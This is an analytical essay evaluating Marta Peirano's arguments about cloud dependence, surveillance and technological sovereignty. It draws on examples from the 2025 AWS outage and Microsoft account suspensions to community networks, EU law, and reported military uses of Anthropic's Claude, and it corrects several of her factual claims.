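Early on 20 October 2025, a large part of Amazon's cloud in northern Virginia stopped working. By Amazon's account, two automated programs were updating the domain name system entries for an internal database service, and one that was running late overwrote a newer entry with an old one. A clean-up routine then deleted the old entry and left a blank. The database was intact, but other systems couldn't look up its address, and many of Amazon's other services depended on it. Engineers restored the entry within about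 three hours, though the after-effects lasted most of the day. The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, the game Roblox and the British tax authority's website, among others.

This supports Peirano's point about dependence. Signal's encryption protects the content of its messages from Amazon, but Signal could not run without Amazon's servers. The outage is much weaker evidence of power, because nobody at Amazon chose it and a publicly owned cloud with one overloaded region could fail in the same way. TechnologyChecker estimates that the Virginia region handles about 43% of all requests to Amazon's cloud. Spreading that load over more regions would do more to prevent a similar failure than changing the owner.

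CIDOB lists natural disasters and human accidents, usually fishing, as the main declared causes of cable failures. Neither involves someone deliberately cutting off a customer.

The best-known recent example involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is disputed who disconnected him, but an official in the Netherlands lost his mailbox after an American president sanctioned him, without an order from a Dutch judge. The court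 itself kept its Microsoft services, contrary to claims that Microsoft shut down the whole institution.

A case from India is clearer. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services, although India had no such sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The power in both cases came from running the accounts, which Microsoft could switch off without owning a cable or even the building where the mail was stored.

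Governments as well as private owners can also cut people off, and the examples in Peirano's 2022 paper are of governments doing so. In November 2019, Iran blocked the internet for 97% of its population for a week to suppress protests. India cut off Kashmir from August that year and unblocked only a hundred or so websites in 2020. Peirano observes that shutdowns are easiest in countries that rely on a single submarine cable. Her evidence suggests that state control of infrastructure could make deliberate shutdowns easier, unless courts or parliaments can stop the government from ordering them.

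### The embassy and the tax haven

In her interview with Taube and Woznicki, Peirano compares the cloud to an embassy. The comparison holds only if intellectual property law keeps the authorities out of companies' servers, and European law does not give companies that protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, lets national regulators demand personal data from a company and enter its premises, including the places where it processes data. The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission inspect the largest platforms and demand explanations of their algorithms. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities. A company can challenge a particular demand in court, but its buildings in Spain are still subject to Spanish law.

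In 2022, Peirano gave a more persuasive reason for the GDPR's troubles with enforcement: regulators lacked the resources, staff and access to supervise large technology companies. In the 2019 interview she cited Snowden's remark that a working GDPR would cost the companies 3% of their yearly revenue in fines. The law allows up to 4%. The largest GDPR fine in the years that followed was €1.2 billion, against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The fine shows that Meta does not have an embassy's immunity, but it was only about 1% of the company's revenue for the previous year, less than Snowden had in mind.

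She also called the cloud a tax haven, meaning a business that local authorities cannot see into and that people overseas control. In 2022 she added that public money pays for this infrastructure. That is misleading as a general description, because the companies finance most of their own cables and data centres, although she also mentions government subsidies. The tax haven comparison does fit the way companies choose their regulator. Google, Meta and several others run their European business from Ireland, so under the GDPR the Irish authority leads most of the big cases against them. Other countries' regulators complained for years that it was too slow.

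The embassy comparison best fits a power Peirano stresses less, a government's ability to obtain data that its country's companies store abroad. An embassy keeps out the host country's police, but its own government can read everything in the building. In 2013 an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft fought the order and won on appeal in 2016. Two years later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires companies subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they keep it. For the content of emails, prosecutors normally need a judge's warrant, which the company can challenge. The EU has since adopted a similar rule in a 2023 regulation that applies from August 2026. It lets a prosecutor in one member state demand electronic evidence from any provider that offers services in the EU, even if the data is stored elsewhere.

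Intelligence agencies have had broader powers. A 2008 US law let them compel American providers to hand over foreigners' communications without a separate court order for each person. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems used the Snowden revelations to challenge the agreements under which companies sent European data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first, Safe Harbour, in 2015. Solera Navarro cites pages 105 to 110 of Peirano's book for this victory. The court struck down the second agreement in 2020, but the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the third in September 2025, partly because the United States had set up a new court to hear Europeans' complaints.

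Storing data in a European building does not guarantee that it stays out of the American authorities' reach. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. If a ministry encrypted its files and kept the only keys, Microsoft would have nothing readable to hand over. But the ministry would have to decrypt the files each time it wanted to work on them in Microsoft's online software.

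## Reception in Spain and Latin America, and the dispute over remedies

### How readers received the book

Taube and Woznicki report that the book reached its sixth edition in Spain within three months. Spanish publishers often call a reprint an *edición*, so this suggests strong demand but doesn't show how many copies it sold. Kalandraka published a Galician translation by Antía Veres and a Portuguese one by Elisabete Ramos. According to the author biography in Peirano's 2022 paper, the New York Times chose the book as one of the two best essays published in Spanish. The biography gives neither the year nor the list, so it is the only support for the claim.

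In Brazil, a Jesuit university institute published a Portuguese translation of Moreno's interview the day after it appeared in La Marea. Peirano presented the book at the Hay Festival in Cartagena, Colombia, in 2020. She had published a newer book, *Contra el futuro* (2022), on the climate crisis, by the time she spoke at the festival's Mexican and Peruvian editions. Hay Festival's *Marta Peirano in conversation with Arturo Marcial Padrón Hernández* (2022) announces a talk in Querétaro on technological sovereignty, democracy and the environment. Hay Festival's *Marta Peirano in conversation with Patricia Pinto* (2023) announces one in Arequipa against "climate feudalism". Acción Cultural Española, a Spanish state agency, supported the Cartagena and Arequipa events, so they partly reflect Spain's promotion of its own authors.

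In March 2026 El hilo, a Latin American news podcast, returned to the 2019 book to discuss the military use of AI. The host, Eliezer Budasoff, recalled the book's account of how the United States reused motion-detection technology from the Vietnam War on its border with Mexico. He also recalled its account of Microsoft employees protesting because the government was using the company's cloud while it separated migrant families. Budasoff said Latin Americans have more reason than others to fear such tools, because the power building the tools values Latin American lives less.

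Both reviews are favourable. Martínez Rosella calls the book essential for people in communication, anthropology and philosophy, and disputes none of it. Petronio urges Brazilian publishers to translate it as soon as possible, though he was writing for a guide that exists to sell Spanish titles abroad. He also mentions unnamed online reviews that call the book "manipulacionista", which could mean that Peirano manipulates her readers or that she sees manipulation everywhere. Petronio replies that a critical book naturally dwells on its subject's bad side, which is true but wouldn't justify a claim that is wrong.

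Some evidence suggests that critics like Peirano overrate manipulation. In a study published in Science in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking during the 2020 US election. After three months, these users had spent less time on the platforms, which supports Peirano's claim that the ranking holds people's attention, but their political polarisation had not measurably changed. However, three months is a short period, and the experiment could not show what years of ranked feeds had already done.

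Martínez Rosella also reports, as part of Peirano's case, that the human attention span has fallen from twelve seconds to eight, less than a fish's. A 2015 Microsoft marketing report made that figure famous, but the BBC could not find any research behind it. The mistake may not be Peirano's, since the same review contains other errors. Martínez Rosella writes that Facebook took two years to reach 50,000 users, when it had a million within its first year, and also gets Palantir's owner wrong. La Marea's interviewer names Peter Thiel as the owner. Thiel co-founded Palantir and sat on Facebook's board, which might explain the confusion.

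### Other critics of the same companies

The Argentine journalist Natalia Zuazo covered much of this ground before Peirano, in *Guerras de internet* (2015) and *Los dueños de internet* (2018). In *De la utopía al monopolio*, the first chapter of the later book, she writes that hundreds of thousands of sites accounted for half of all internet traffic in 2007, but by 2014 only 35 companies did. She calls Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and Amazon the "Club of Five" and compares them with the half-dozen countries that took a quarter of the world between 1876 and 1915. The empires wanted new customers for their factories, and Facebook's Free Basics offered poor countries free but limited internet access that included Facebook.

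Zuazo worries most about inequality, and Peirano about surveillance. Zuazo also thinks the companies rule largely by consent, because people want what they sell, whereas Peirano puts more weight on concealment. Consent better explains why people keep using the services even when they know about the data collection. Zuazo's comparison of the five companies to empires is much weaker, since she says herself that they rose without violence.

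Google's Firmina cable shows how little influence a weaker state may have. Google planned a route of about 13,500 kilometres from South Carolina to Las Toninas in Argentina, with branches to Brazil and Uruguay. Argentina's regulator approved it in August 2022, citing growing demand for capacity. Baladron and Rivero (2022), in *Los cables de la Red, en unas pocas manos*, ask whether Latin American states can set minimum conditions for such projects, beyond issuing permits, attracting investment and collecting taxes. Most South American traffic already went through the United States. In 2012 the regional union UNASUR had announced a fibre ring to join its members' national networks, with new cables to Africa and Europe, but the members never built it.

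Peirano writes with the European Union in mind, whose market is large enough that Google will change its products to stay in it. Argentina has no comparable leverage. But Baladron and Rivero note that Uruguay's state telecoms company, Antel, owns cables that land in Las Toninas, some of them jointly with private partners. A small state can therefore own part of its internet connection, although Uruguay still depends on American cloud services.

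The Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap attributes the power of technology companies more to their control of knowledge than to infrastructure such as cables. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), she argues that the leading companies are "intellectual monopolies", which absorb research by universities, start-ups and other firms and keep most of the profit. On this view, a country could own its data centres and still depend on Microsoft or Amazon for the software and expertise that make them useful. Peirano's emphasis on infrastructure leaves a serious gap because it doesn't account for this dependence.

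The Basque writer Ekaitz Cancela, who wrote *Despertar del sueño tecnológico* (2019) and *Utopías digitales* (2023), treats surveillance as a consequence of capitalism. He wants digital tools that let people organise production and meet their needs outside the market, so replacing American companies with European ones would not satisfy him. Peirano also criticises capitalism, but in 2022 she proposed using public money to help a thousand small technology companies grow.

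In desdeabajo's *César Rendueles estamos viviendo el reverso oscuro del Silicon Valley amable* (2026), the Spanish sociologist César Rendueles says that today's dread of technology repeats the mistake of the old enthusiasm, because both attribute too much power to machines and ignore the social processes behind them. He doesn't mention Peirano, but his criticism applies to parts of her work, such as her talk of total control. Her recent position is closer to his, however. She told El hilo that people often call her a Luddite although she has been a technology enthusiast since childhood, and that the technical solutions already exist and only the politics is missing.

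Rendueles also criticises the free culture movement, in which Peirano was active. He says it failed to imagine lasting organisations, such as universities, unions or cooperatives, that could keep people cooperating on a large scale and let them decide things politically. Peirano's remedies need organisations of this kind.

### Small networks and free software

When La Marea asked Peirano what she would do first as European industry commissioner, she said she would help European companies lay fibre where there was none, or make it easier for rural cooperatives to lay it. In her 2022 paper she imagined hundreds of thousands of small networks alongside the commercial one, but not dependent on it. Neighbourhoods, schools, hospitals or local energy and water projects would run them. Some would use radio, and some would switch on only in an emergency.

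One example is guifi.net, which began in 2004 in rural Catalonia, where commercial providers offered poor connections. Residents put antennas on their roofs and later laid fibre. By 2015 it had nearly 30,000 working nodes, according to a paper by Roger Baig and colleagues in the journal Computer Networks. Anyone who accepts the shared rules may join, and companies can sell internet access over the common network.

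A foundation divides the network's costs among those companies according to how much each uses it. Suppose the shared network in one town costs €10,000 a year. Company A has paid €6,000 but carries only 20% of the traffic, and company B has paid €4,000 and carries 80%. A's share is €2,000 and B's is €8,000, so B owes A €4,000. This stops a company from using other people's cables without paying its share, and it is the sort of lasting institution that Rendueles says free culture lacked.

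So community networks can grow well beyond a few enthusiasts. But most of guifi.net is in Catalonia, it has to buy long-distance connections from commercial carriers, and its users still send their photographs to the same data centres as everyone else. A cooperative can own the last few kilometres of a network fairly cheaply, whereas an ocean cable costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some evidence also supports Peirano's emergency networks. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, a small community wireless network in Red Hook, Brooklyn, kept running, and the federal emergency agency connected it to a satellite link so that residents could get online. The network helped because it was local, but it needed outside infrastructure for internet access.

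For software, Peirano relies on the General Public License (GPL). "GPL is my religion", she told Taube and Woznicki. The licence lets anyone use, study and change a program, but whoever distributes a changed version must share its source code on the same terms. She wants local improvements to spread in the same way, much as every Uber car gets what one Uber car learns. But a cloud provider can change a GPL program, run it on its own servers and sell access without distributing a copy, so it doesn't have to share its changes. A stricter version, the Affero GPL, covers this case, but no licence provides the servers a community would need.

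Small systems may also be less secure. Peirano answers that large ones are a monoculture, in which one flaw exposes everybody. Her example is NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine by Russian military hackers that spread around the world through a weakness in Windows. The attack supports her point about Windows, but the hackers first got in through updates to an accounting program made by a small Ukrainian company. So although variety limits how far an infection spreads, small suppliers with few security staff can be the easiest way in.

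### Public control and European law

Peirano's boldest proposal in 2022 was to make Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple sell their European operations to a cooperative of local technology companies. She took the idea from President Trump, who in 2020 ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. She argued that Trump had no proof that TikTok spied on Americans, while Snowden had given Europe proof about the American platforms.

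ByteDance agreed to hand over control only in December 2025, after Congress had passed a law and the Supreme Court had upheld it. The buyers included Oracle, an American cloud provider, so the forced sale moved power from one set of large owners to another. Peirano does not say who would pay for Google's European business, or how it would run without software and engineers in California.

She also had high hopes for the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which she expected would soon let WhatsApp users message people on other services. WhatsApp began allowing this in Europe in November 2025, at first with two little-known apps. She wrote that the act would stop the giants from buying small European competitors, but it only obliges them to inform the European Commission of planned purchases. The Commission has at least enforced the act, fining Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April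 2025.

European attempts to build a rival cloud have gone worse. Gaia-X, a cloud project that began in 2019, was meant to protect Europe's control over its data. Peirano blames its troubles on the decision in 2021 to admit Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Palantir, Huawei and Alibaba. Admitting them caused conflict, but Gaia-X mainly wrote common standards and never set out to build a European competitor to Amazon. Synergy Research Group put European providers' share of the European cloud market at about 15% in 2025.

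Changing what governments buy looks more promising. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in 2025. It expects to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of about €9 million. The state did not have to nationalise anything to gain the kind of sovereignty Peirano defines in her paper, since it can inspect the programs and change supplier.

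Russia's "sovereign internet" law shows what sovereignty can mean without safeguards. It makes operators install equipment that inspects packets, lets the regulator block content without a court order, and provides for a national domain name system. (Peirano dates the law to October 2020, but Putin signed it in May 2019.) She warns that the government could use the domain name system to send people who look up Wikipedia to an altered copy without their noticing. In her own plan, scientific institutions, courts and the press would oversee data collection, and biometric databases would disappear. Like Putin's law, her plan would take control away from foreign companies, but it differs in having these checks.

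### Applying the argument to AI

El hilo interviewed Peirano on 27 March 2026, a month after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company went to court over the government's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk.

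Peirano said that AI had changed surveillance. For years, companies and governments collected more data than their analysts could read. Palantir's software made incompatible records searchable in one place, and a model like Claude can now interpret them as they arrive. In her view, this created a system that can watch, understand and act in real time, which did not exist five years earlier. But faster analysis does not guarantee an up-to-date picture, because a model can process old records just as quickly as new ones.

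She gets the history of the Pentagon contract wrong. She said that the Biden administration had called in the AI companies in 2025 and that Anthropic got the contract. Biden left office that January, and the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that summer, under Trump. She may have been thinking of November 2024, when Biden was still president and Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon to bring Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies.

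The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that Claude was reportedly running in Palantir's Maven system at the time of the war on Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab.

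Peirano said that the government itself had confirmed both uses, but her explanation relied on an inference from officials' descriptions of analysing data in real time. She reasoned that only an AI model could do that and that Claude was the only one they had. This doesn't follow, because the Pentagon was using other AI software to analyse drone footage years before Claude existed. She was more careful about the choice of targets, saying that people might infer Claude's involvement "pero no podemos saberlo" (but we cannot know).

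She was less careful about immigration raids. She said that agents use Palantir's ELITE program, equipped with Claude, to find places where many deportable people might live, and that they have caught US citizens this way. She concluded that the government already uses Claude to pursue citizens. ELITE exists and immigration agents have detained citizens, but she offered no evidence that Claude was part of the program. The 2024 partnership was for defence and intelligence agencies, which do not include the immigration police.

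She then argued that a company shares responsibility for what a government does with its model. A government can buy a helicopter and use it as it likes, she said, but a model like Claude is a service that runs in a cloud, usually outside the state's own premises, so the company takes part in its use and cannot disclaim responsibility for the result. This applies her older argument about infrastructure well, and the dispute with the Pentagon supports it, since Anthropic had conditions to defend. But Amodei's answer about Minab suggests that a company may know very little about how its model is used on classified systems. And a government that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers is in a position much closer to that of the helicopter buyer.

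Peirano noticed that a company was restraining a government, a reversal of the usual roles. She did not take this as a reason to trust companies, because nobody elected their owners. She wants AI to be a collective project led by universities, as the early internet was. Public institutions have already built large models. More than a thousand researchers worked on BLOOM, which they trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, and two Swiss universities released Apertus in 2025 with its training data and methods open to inspection. Neither matched the best commercial models of its time. The early internet needed a common standard and modest public funding, whereas the leading AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Universities would therefore need far more public money than they did in the 1980s or would have to settle for smaller models.
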